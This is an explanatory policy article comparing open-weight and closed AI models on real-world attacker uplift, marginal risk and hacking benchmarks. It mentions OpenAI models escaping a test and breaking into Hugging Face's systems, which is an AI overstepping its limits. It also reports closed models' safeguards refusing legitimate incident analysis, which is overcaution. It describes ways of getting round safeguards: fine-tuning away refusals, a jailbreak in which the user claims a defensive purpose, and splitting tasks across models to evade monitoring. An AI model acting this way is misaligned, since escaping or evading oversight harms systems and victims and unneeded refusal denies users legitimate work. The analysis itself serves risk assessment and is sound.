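# Whether an open-weight model that matches a closed model on benchmarks gives the same real-world uplift

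## Open and closed models, uplift and marginal risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls or licenses. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.AI are open-weight. OpenAI's best-known models are closed, but it has also released open-weight models called gpt-oss. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

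An open-weight model that matches a closed model on benchmarks may not give an attacker the same help, because two models with the same score can differ in price, ease of use and whether anyone is watching. If they did give the same help, anyone who wanted to misuse the closed model to break into computer systems or work on a biological weapon could use the free one instead. The closed model would then add no danger, and its developer could be less cautious.

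### What a release of weights gives away

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations. The developer sets them through training, which means running an enormous number of examples through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. Anyone with the file and strong enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch.

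Journalists often call open-weight models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that the term normally means the code and data are public too, whereas many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

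### Three routes to a model

The first route is the developer's own service, either a chat application or a programming interface (API) through which a customer's software sends requests. Two layers of protection make it harder for a malicious user to get a harmful answer. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model. System-level safeguards are whatever the service's operator adds around it, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Neither layer is fully reliable. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusals, and researchers have trained refusals away using the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. But the developer can at least notice such misuse and respond to it.

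Open-weight models have this route too, because their developers often sell access alongside the download. What changes is that customers can go elsewhere.

Users can access an open-weight model through a third-party host, a company that sells access to a model it did not develop. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives Together and Amazon Bedrock as examples. The model keeps its trained refusals, and the host may add its own filters and monitoring. By default, the developer does not see what users ask, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers and hosts could agree on some monitoring, since a host knows which models it runs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) outlines one possible form of monitoring, an automated system that keeps and inspects a customer's records only when a precise detector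 signals a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen.

The last route is self-hosting, in which people run the downloaded weights on hardware they own or rent. When they own the hardware, the user is the only operator. A cloud company that rents out hardware would find it much harder than a model host to monitor what a customer's model writes. Such monitoring might require advances in confidential computing (techniques for processing data without exposing it), and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that it would be legally or commercially viable at the necessary scale. System-level safeguards are therefore optional for anyone who self-hosts. A developer can publish filters with the weights, but a user with access to the model can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model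 Risk Management*).

The remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, which are built into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

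### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can close its own service and a host can drop a model, but nobody can delete the weights from the computers of people who have already copied them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot similarly recall downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month from the model library Hugging Face.

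Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from a library will still keep many casual malicious users from finding a copy, though motivated ones will find one elsewhere. Some releases never depend on a library. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

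A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published, so some developers now release models in steps. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access and sold it through an API, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This matters when comparing risk because an open-weight model permanently adds to the tools available to everyone, while a closed model adds to them only as long as its developer keeps offering it.

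### Uplift, risk and the baseline

Two models have capability parity when they score similarly on a stated set of tests. The tests have to be named each time because similar scores on biology exam questions are poor evidence that two models are equally good at breaking into a network.

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task because they have the model. Researchers estimate it by comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it with, say, only the internet. Risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people try and how much damage a success would do. A model's absolute risk is the expected harm from it compared with a world without such models. Its marginal risk is the expected harm it adds to what people can already do with the baseline, which is the set of other tools the analyst assumes they have.

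Bolt cutters illustrate the difference between marginal and absolute risk. Suppose a hardware shop starts selling bolt cutters across the road from a shop that already sells a pair that cuts the same chains. Bicycle thieves gain almost nothing from the second shop, so its marginal risk is close to zero. The absolute risk from bolt cutters is unchanged, and thieves still use them to steal bicycles. The second shop's marginal risk would no longer be negligible if it charged a tenth of the price or stayed open all night, or if the first shop recorded every buyer's name.

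The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's measured uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 2 per cent chance of completing an attack with search engines and textbooks, 6 per cent if it also has an open-weight model, and 7 per cent if it has a closed model, with or without the open one. The closed model's uplift is five percentage points over search engines and textbooks, but only one point over the open-weight model. Whether one point is tolerable depends on how many such groups there are and how much harm the attack would do.

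Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can appear to add no significant risk over the previous one even as total risk increases.

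Analysts accept this weakness because absolute risk is so hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues note, and there is little data to estimate their probability. Analysts can often tell that one tool is more dangerous than another without knowing how dangerous either is. Other industries also reason this way; for example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

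### Where marginal risk entered the debate

In early 2024 the debate was over whether companies should release model weights at all. Critics warned of bioweapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and fake sexual images, and often supported their case by showing that an open model would produce something alarming. Kapoor and colleagues, a group led from Princeton and Stanford, replied that this evidence was incomplete, because a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. They asked how much risk open models add beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

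Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have; describes the risk without open models; describes the existing defences; presents evidence of what open models add; considers how easily defenders could adapt; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the studies were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society.

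They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users were fine-tuning open image models to depict specific individuals, and the models ran on a phone or a laptop. So the method's results do not always favour openness. They made the first judgement about the models of February 2024, and they expected marginal risk to change as capabilities and defences did.

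NTIA, part of the US Department of Commerce, took up the idea in a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested by executive order. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with downloadable weights than with closed models of the same class. It had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models already public, because a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

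Few risks could pass all three on the evidence available at the time. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also warned against reading its test to mean that the existence of equally unsafe systems makes it wise to distribute another.

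### The comparison turned round

Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA both asked what a proposed open release would add to existing tools, including closed models. The question here is instead what a closed model still adds once an open-weight model has matched it on some set of tests and become part of the baseline. Several closed developers already allow for comparisons with rivals' models in their safety policies.

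Let R be the expected harm in a world with a given set of tools, where N is ordinary tools such as search engines, O is the open-weight model and C is the closed one. The marginal risk of the closed model is R(N+O+C) − R(N+O), and that of the open-weight model is R(N+O+C) − R(N+C). If the two models are perfect substitutes, both differences are zero, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds no expected harm. But the harm the two models add together, R(N+O+C) − R(N), may be very large. A marginal risk of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. For the closed developer, it means only that withdrawing its model would not reduce expected harm while the open one remains available.

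Even that much requires the two models to be about equally useful to an attacker, which a benchmark score does not establish. Six differences could make one more useful than the other.

Open weights are free, but the largest models need substantial hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, which is why Tse and colleagues expect the added risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A third-party host removes much of this obstacle for anyone willing to use the model as the host offers it. Novices who cannot set up a server, or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, may still get more from a polished application than from an equally capable model they must run themselves. Uplift also depends on agent software, the program that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same weights can do much more with a good program than with a poor one, so a test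 that supplies the software for both models may conceal a gap that a real attacker would have to close. Reliability matters most in tasks with many steps. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, a model that completes each of twenty steps 99 per cent of the time finishes about four attempts in five, while one that manages 95 per cent finishes about one in three.

The remaining two differences should make the open-weight model more useful to an attacker. The first is the effort needed to remove refusals, which is done by fine-tuning an open model or jailbreaking a closed one. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that assessors should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it, but can judge a closed model as deployed, with its safeguards on. The second is the developer's ability to monitor use, which self-hosting removes. The value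 of monitoring depends on the kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a request to find flaws in software may come from its owner or from a thief, and that a developer monitoring a closed model still has to work out which.

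## The argument from equal capability to equal uplift

The argument that a closed model stops adding danger once an open-weight model has matched it has four steps:

1. The open-weight model scores as well as the closed one on the relevant benchmarks.
2. Anyone can get the open-weight model.
3. So an attacker who cannot use the closed model loses nothing.
4. So the closed model adds no risk.

Williams and colleagues criticise how closed developers use the argument but grant that it is intuitively reasonable. A company that keeps strict protections while a similar model has none may be spending time and money without making anyone appreciably safer.

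Premise 1 is usually true only of closed models that are a few months old. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, so the developer of the newest closed model can't use the argument yet. The gap also depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four months older on short hacking tasks, but only like one almost seven months older on long simulated attacks.

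Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, step 3 follows only if equal scores mean equal help to an attacker. Each of the six differences between open and closed models puts some part of the argument in doubt. Hardware costs and ease of use cast doubt on premise 2, because many people who can download the weights cannot turn them into a working assistant. Reliability casts doubt on premise 1, because models that score equally on short tasks can perform unequally on long ones. Agent software undermines the inference from the premises to step 3, because an attacker who downloads the weights does not get the testers' agent software.

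Refusals and monitoring also affect step 3, but in the opposite direction, because both give an attacker reasons to prefer the open model. That would make the uplift unequal but support the conclusion that the closed model adds no risk.

Williams and colleagues name three more conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same if a company lowers its protections to match an equally capable rival's. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For instance, a would-be attacker may have heard only of the most famous model and try that one, even though an obscure one would help more.

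### The chance of success as a product

An attacker who wants a model's help with a harmful task has to get through four stages. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one, given success at the stages before:

**chance of success = can run the model × gets it to help × completes the task with that help × nobody stops the attempt**

Running an open-weight model takes hardware and some technical skill, or a third-party host, while using a closed one usually takes an account. To get help, the user has to get past refusals and filters. Completing the task depends on the model's ability, the agent software around it, and the user's skill in directing it and spotting its mistakes. The developer may close the account to stop an attempt, and the victim's security staff or the police may also stop it.

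A benchmark mainly measures whether a model can complete the task. The testers already have the model running, they want to know what it can do, and nobody is trying to catch them. AISI's simulated networks, for example, contain no active defenders. Two models that are equally good at completing a task can still give an attacker different chances of success, because the other three factors may differ. A disadvantage in one factor can also cancel an advantage in another, so a model that doubles an attacker's chance of completing the task is no more useful overall if the attacker is half as likely to get it to help.

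Published risk models have a similar form. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the number of actors who would attempt an attack, how often they launch it, the probability that its steps succeed, and the harm from a success. The four-stage product breaks down only the probability of success. The paper also distinguishes three kinds of uplift, in which AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, lets the attacker launch more attacks, or brings larger and better-defended victims within reach. It had to rely on experts to estimate how a given benchmark score would change each factor, because the score alone does not show this.

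Researchers can measure some of the other factors. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that hires people to attack its safeguards and records how much effort they need to get past them. The developer then uses a model to estimate how much that effort would deter real attackers. Safeguards can reduce misuse even when they are breakable, because some people give up.

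Suppose each attacker picks the model that offers the better chance and tries once. With both models available, the chance of success is the larger of the two. Without the closed model, it is the chance with the open one. So the closed model adds, for that attacker,

**max(0, chance with closed model − chance with open model)**

and its marginal risk, counted in expected successes, is the sum of this over all attackers. The sum is zero only if no attacker would do better with the closed model. Step 3 is thus a claim about every attacker, and a single group for whom it fails is enough to leave the closed model with some marginal risk.

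### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 novices and 100 skilled actors each make one attempt by the best route available to them. Nobody succeeds without a model, and every success does the same harm.

Twenty per cent of the novices can run the open-weight model and 1 per cent of those succeed, which gives 2 expected successes. All the skilled actors can run it and 10 per cent succeed, which gives another 10, for a total of 12.

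Anyone can open an account with the closed model, and it is slightly more helpful than the open model to those who get past its safeguards. Ten per cent of novices get past the safeguards, 2 per cent of those would complete the task, and the developer stops half of them. A novice's chance of success is therefore 10% × 2% × 50%, or 0.1 per cent. The 200 novices who can run the open model use it instead, because it gives them a 1 per cent chance. The other 800 use the closed model and add 0.8 expected successes. Skilled actors all stay with the open model, because it gives them a 10 per cent chance, compared with 30% × 12% × 50%, or 1.8 per cent, with the closed model.

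With both models available, there are 12.8 expected successes, of which the closed model contributes 0.8. If the closed model were the only one available, there would be 2.8, with 1 from the novices and 1.8 from the skilled actors. Its marginal risk is therefore above zero but below its absolute risk. The open model's marginal contribution is much larger, at 12.8 − 2.8 = 10.

Suppose the closed developer concludes from the 0.8 that its protections achieve nothing, and removes them. Each novice then has a 2 per cent chance of success with the closed model, and each skilled actor has a 12 per cent chance. Everyone prefers the closed model to the open one, and expected successes rise to 20 + 12, or 32. The closed model's marginal contribution rises from 0.8 to 20, a 25-fold increase. The table also shows the two cases in which the developer removes only some of the protections.

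| Protections on the closed model | Expected successes with the closed model alone | With both models | Closed model's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and monitoring | 2.8 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Refusals and filters only | 5.6 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Monitoring only | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| None | 32 | 32 | 20 |

The skilled actors switch to the closed model only in the last row, where both protections are dropped. Either protection alone is enough to keep them on the open model, so dropping both adds more than the two separate increases combined. Refusals and filters matter more than monitoring here only because, in the invented figures, they block 90 per cent of novices, while monitoring stops half of those who remain.

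The marginal risk in the first row is low because the protections are in place, so it cannot justify removing them. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards needs to estimate the model's marginal risk with the relaxed safeguards.

Some of the simplifications affect the result. Allowing each attacker only one attempt understates the open model's usefulness for repeatable crimes such as fraud, because an attacker who hosts the model can try again without losing an account. Treating every success as equally harmful ignores differences in severity. An extra 0.8 expected thefts of customer data might be tolerable on top of 12, but an extra 0.8 expected pandemics would not be, however many the open model was already likely to cause.

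### Which differences leave risk with the closed developer

Only some of the six differences between the models show that the closed one must still add risk, so only those can be used to reply to the four-step argument.

A closed developer's product directly adds marginal risk when it is easier to use, has better agent software or is more reliable than the open model. Each of these raises an attacker's chance of running the model or completing the task, and an attacker who loses access to the closed model loses that advantage. Hardware costs work the same way. In the example, the closed model's whole marginal contribution comes from the 800 novices, who use it because they cannot run the open one.

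Refusals and monitoring reduce the closed model's marginal risk as long as they work, and the reduction can be large. In the example, a skilled actor has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards and a 50 per cent chance of escaping the monitoring, so the closed model would have to complete the task about two times in three to give the actor a better chance than the open model's 10 per cent. The closed developer still adds risk only where these protections fail, as when a jailbreak spreads or nobody notices a fake account, or where the developer drops them. If the closed model can do something that the open one cannot do at all, protections still reduce the risk, but all the remaining risk is marginal, because the open model could not have contributed to it.

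The comparison also depends on how well the open model's refusals hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Users may also be able to bypass the refusals without removing them. Soon after Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a consultant who watches Russian-language hacking forums told Axios that users there were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Some reported that it was enough to tell the model they wanted to protect their company from attack.

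Strict refusals can make a closed model less useful than an open one that it beats on benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the model library, and its staff wanted AI to help analyse the intrusion. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work, because it involved real attack commands and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model with lower benchmark scores, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when staff would normally have needed days. An attacker whose requests look equally suspicious would have the same reason to choose the open model.

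A closed model's developer can also change the model's marginal risk from month to month by tightening or loosening its protections, which the open model's developer can no longer do after releasing the weights.

### Attackers who use both models

The calculation so far covers attackers who use only one model. An attacker with access to both may do better by combining them, since two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. The attacker could divide a task into parts, give the closed model the difficult parts that look innocent, and use an open model with its refusals removed for the rest. The closed model's safeguards would have little to detect, because no single request would reveal the purpose.

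Open weights may also help an attacker get more help from a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. These vulnerabilities are harder to find by testing the closed model alone, because its developer controls and monitors access. An attacker who finds one that both models share would be more likely to get the closed model to help.

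If combining the models raises each skilled actor's chance in the example from 10 to 11 per cent, that adds one expected success. The closed model's marginal contribution then rises from 0.8 to 1.8, even though no skilled actor would choose it over the open model. If the models were only substitutes, as the four-step argument assumes, a better open model would always reduce the closed model's contribution, but it can increase that contribution when attackers use the models as complements.

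### Lambert, Uren and Saxe

Two models made the argument urgent in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. In June Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Three commentators disagreed about what open-weight models meant for the danger from closed ones.

In April, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded to fears of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Lambert argued that weights alone would not reproduce such a system, which would also need agent software that the model could use effectively and enough computing power to run. Lambert guessed that serving a model of about 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of 100 high-end AI chips and cost around $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could use it than download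 it. Lambert added that open models had kept pace better on key benchmarks than on robust work as agents in varied situations.

This objection to step 3 is sound, but its strength depends on the model's size. Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tested AI models' hacking abilities, doubts that hardware costs will hold attackers back for long. He told ChinaTalk, in an interview for *cyber apocalypse now*, that a machine small enough for a bedroom could already run a trillion-parameter model close to the frontier. Saxe's claim is compatible with Lambert's, because Lambert had in mind a model about eight times as large. Lambert also conceded that developers can learn much of what they need for coding from public data, so open models might stay closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Lambert (2026) returned to the question in October, in *Was I wrong about open models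 & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures.

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, took nearly the opposite view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026). Uren called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on securing computer systems. The main example was a hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren argued that the same hacker could now automate as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running locally.

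That is a plausible judgement, but the low-skilled attacker in this case succeeded with closed models, and nobody has rerun the attacks with the open one. Uren also accepted that open models could not yet carry out fully automated campaigns and were mainly speeding up the work of expert users. There may therefore still be people, like the 800 novices, who get something from a closed model that they cannot get elsewhere. Restrictions can also still be useful until a capability spreads. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses. Uren's advice to strengthen defences is good whether or not restrictions provide that time.

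About a week after GLM-5.2's release, Saxe went further than Uren and argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the open model was the greater danger. According to Saxe, even attackers who kept their fake accounts open and worded their prompts cleverly enough to get help from leading closed models had risked exposure. The provider logged everything, so if anyone discovered the attackers later, the logs would reveal their methods and targets. Saxe thought this risk was great enough to limit attackers' use of AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed it, since an attacker could run the model privately on eight high-end chips and, in Saxe's view, trivially fine-tune it to accept any request. Meanwhile, defenders could not get Mythos, which ran on servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock.

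The worked example gives the same ranking, with a marginal contribution of 10 for the open model and 0.8 for the closed one. But both the example and Saxe's argument depend on the closed model being monitored. Saxe accepts that some attackers will get access along with the defenders, so the argument supports giving more defenders access to monitored models but gives developers no reason to stop monitoring.

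Saxe also predicted a criminal market in access to near-frontier open-weight models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. Such a market would remove the obstacle that keeps most novices in the example from using the open model. If all 1,000 novices could use it, with the same 1 per cent chance of success, they would add 10 expected successes to the skilled actors' 10. Nobody would then choose the protected closed model, so its marginal contribution would be zero. Step 4 would be true, even though total expected successes had risen from 12.8 to 20. The closed developer would still have to keep its protections, because removing them would raise the total to 32.

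It is uncertain how quickly attackers will adopt these tools. The consultant who described the forum discussions to Axios also said that much of the AI-generated malware in circulation was not very good and that attackers' skill lagged behind their ambitions. In the later ChinaTalk interview, Saxe said that the measured damage that would not have happened without AI was still fairly small. Saxe suggested that this is partly because criminal gangs are businesses that adopt new technology at their own pace, and that there is no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to do so faster than a consulting firm such as Deloitte.

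## Capability and reliability tests

The four-step argument starts from the premise that an open-weight model scores as well as a closed one, but whether it does depends on the test. In July 2026, the same two models were 1.5 percentage points apart on science questions and 38 points apart on a programming task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had shared with only a few partners. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests AI models. The table gives seven of the nine results as percentages, along with those of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that Anthropic had released publicly.

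| Test | Task | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
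| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known browser flaws | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The open model appears to have caught up in the first two rows but not in the last two. On GPQA Diamond, it scores slightly above Opus 4.8, and its gap to Mythos Preview is smaller than the standard error of either score.

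ExploitBench is the test in the table closest to real hacking. It measures how well a model can write exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or security flaw, in a program. The benchmark has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per vulnerability, from easy ones such as crashing the program to the hardest, arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of all flags captured.

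### Why the gap changes with the test

One possible reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model's score then partly measures memory. Public tests are more exposed to this because their questions and answers circulate online. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI describes as uncontaminated. The table shows a similar pattern, with GLM-5.2 trailing Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 38 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test.

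Contamination cannot be the whole explanation. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are also public, and GLM-5.2 trails badly on both. Closed models may have seen the public tests too, so contamination narrows a gap only if the open model gained more from it. The two programming tests also differ in size as well as secrecy, since fixing one reported fault is usually a smaller job than rewriting a whole tool.

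Another reason is saturation, which means that models answer nearly every question correctly and few questions are left to separate them. OTIS AIME has 30 problems, so the gap of 0.9 percentage points between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is about a quarter of one problem.

The statistical model that CAISI uses to combine its tests gives a sense of how much saturation can hide. It assigns each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at

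**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one AI model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty, so the ratio is the same on every question. As a rough illustration, the ExploitBench scores can be treated as probabilities. GLM-5.2's 21.4 per cent corresponds to odds of about 0.27, and Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent to odds of about 1.34, about five times as high. The PortBench scores give a ratio between five and six. On GPQA Diamond, where GLM-5.2 is already near the top of the scale at 91.4 per cent, a model with five times its odds would score 98 per cent, less than seven points higher.

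But Mythos Preview scored only 92.9, so saturation doesn't fully explain the near-tie either. A few questions with wrong answer keys could limit every strong model's score, although GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two experts answered correctly. The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview's advantage is larger in building exploits than in answering science questions, a difference that a single ability number cannot represent.

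Biology is harder to judge because none of these benchmarks tests the skills someone would need to make a weapon. GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience test scientific reasoning and knowledge. CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions, but it graded whether they answered and in how much detail, without checking accuracy. The evidence of parity in biology comes mostly from general science tests, and the best-known of them is close to saturation.

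Small gaps deserve little weight, whichever model is ahead, because the way testers run a model can affect its score more. CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, which is more than the difference between any two models on the mathematics tests. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also varied between two assessments in the same month, from 21.4 per cent to 24 per cent. Such variation could explain a gap of two or three points, but not one of 36.

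### Short tasks and a 32-step attack

The gap may also grow with task length. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven months on long attacks.

The short tasks were 70 problems in areas such as web hacking, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its original code). AISI graded them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suited someone technical who knew little about security, 25 suited a security worker with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels.

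The long attack takes place on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

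DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, dropped even further relative to closed models between the short tasks and the range. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. If the model lost track, better agent software might partly fix the open model's disadvantage on long attacks. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. An attacker who downloads the weights can fine-tune them for hacking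 and try different prompts and tools.

The ranges are also easier than a well-defended company network. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This probably improves every model's results, but perhaps not equally. A model that makes more mistakes before finding the right step would set off more alarms, so defenders might widen the gap between models.

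In July, AISI and CAISI tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a clear improvement on GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. The benchmark score hid this difference because it included partial credit. Kimi K3 could produce some parts of an exploit but could not assemble them into one that took full control, and the parts alone are of little use to an attacker who needs to take over a machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop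 exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to assemble such parts as what most worried Anthropic when it tested Mythos Preview internally.

Closed models also score lower when only complete exploits count. *ExploitGym* tests whether models can produce working exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 per cent). Even the leading closed models were therefore far from solving exploit development, which left plenty of room for models to differ.

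The leading closed models of July 2026 could achieve full code execution in V8, which the best open models in these tests could not do at all. Any attack that depended on this ability and got past the closed developers' protections would therefore have counted entirely as marginal risk. The same did not apply to Opus 4.6, because GLM-5.2 already matched it on AISI's short tasks and CAISI put the two models' overall hacking ability at a similar level.

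### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement over its lag

GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August, came much closer. Z.AI trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company compared it with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations.

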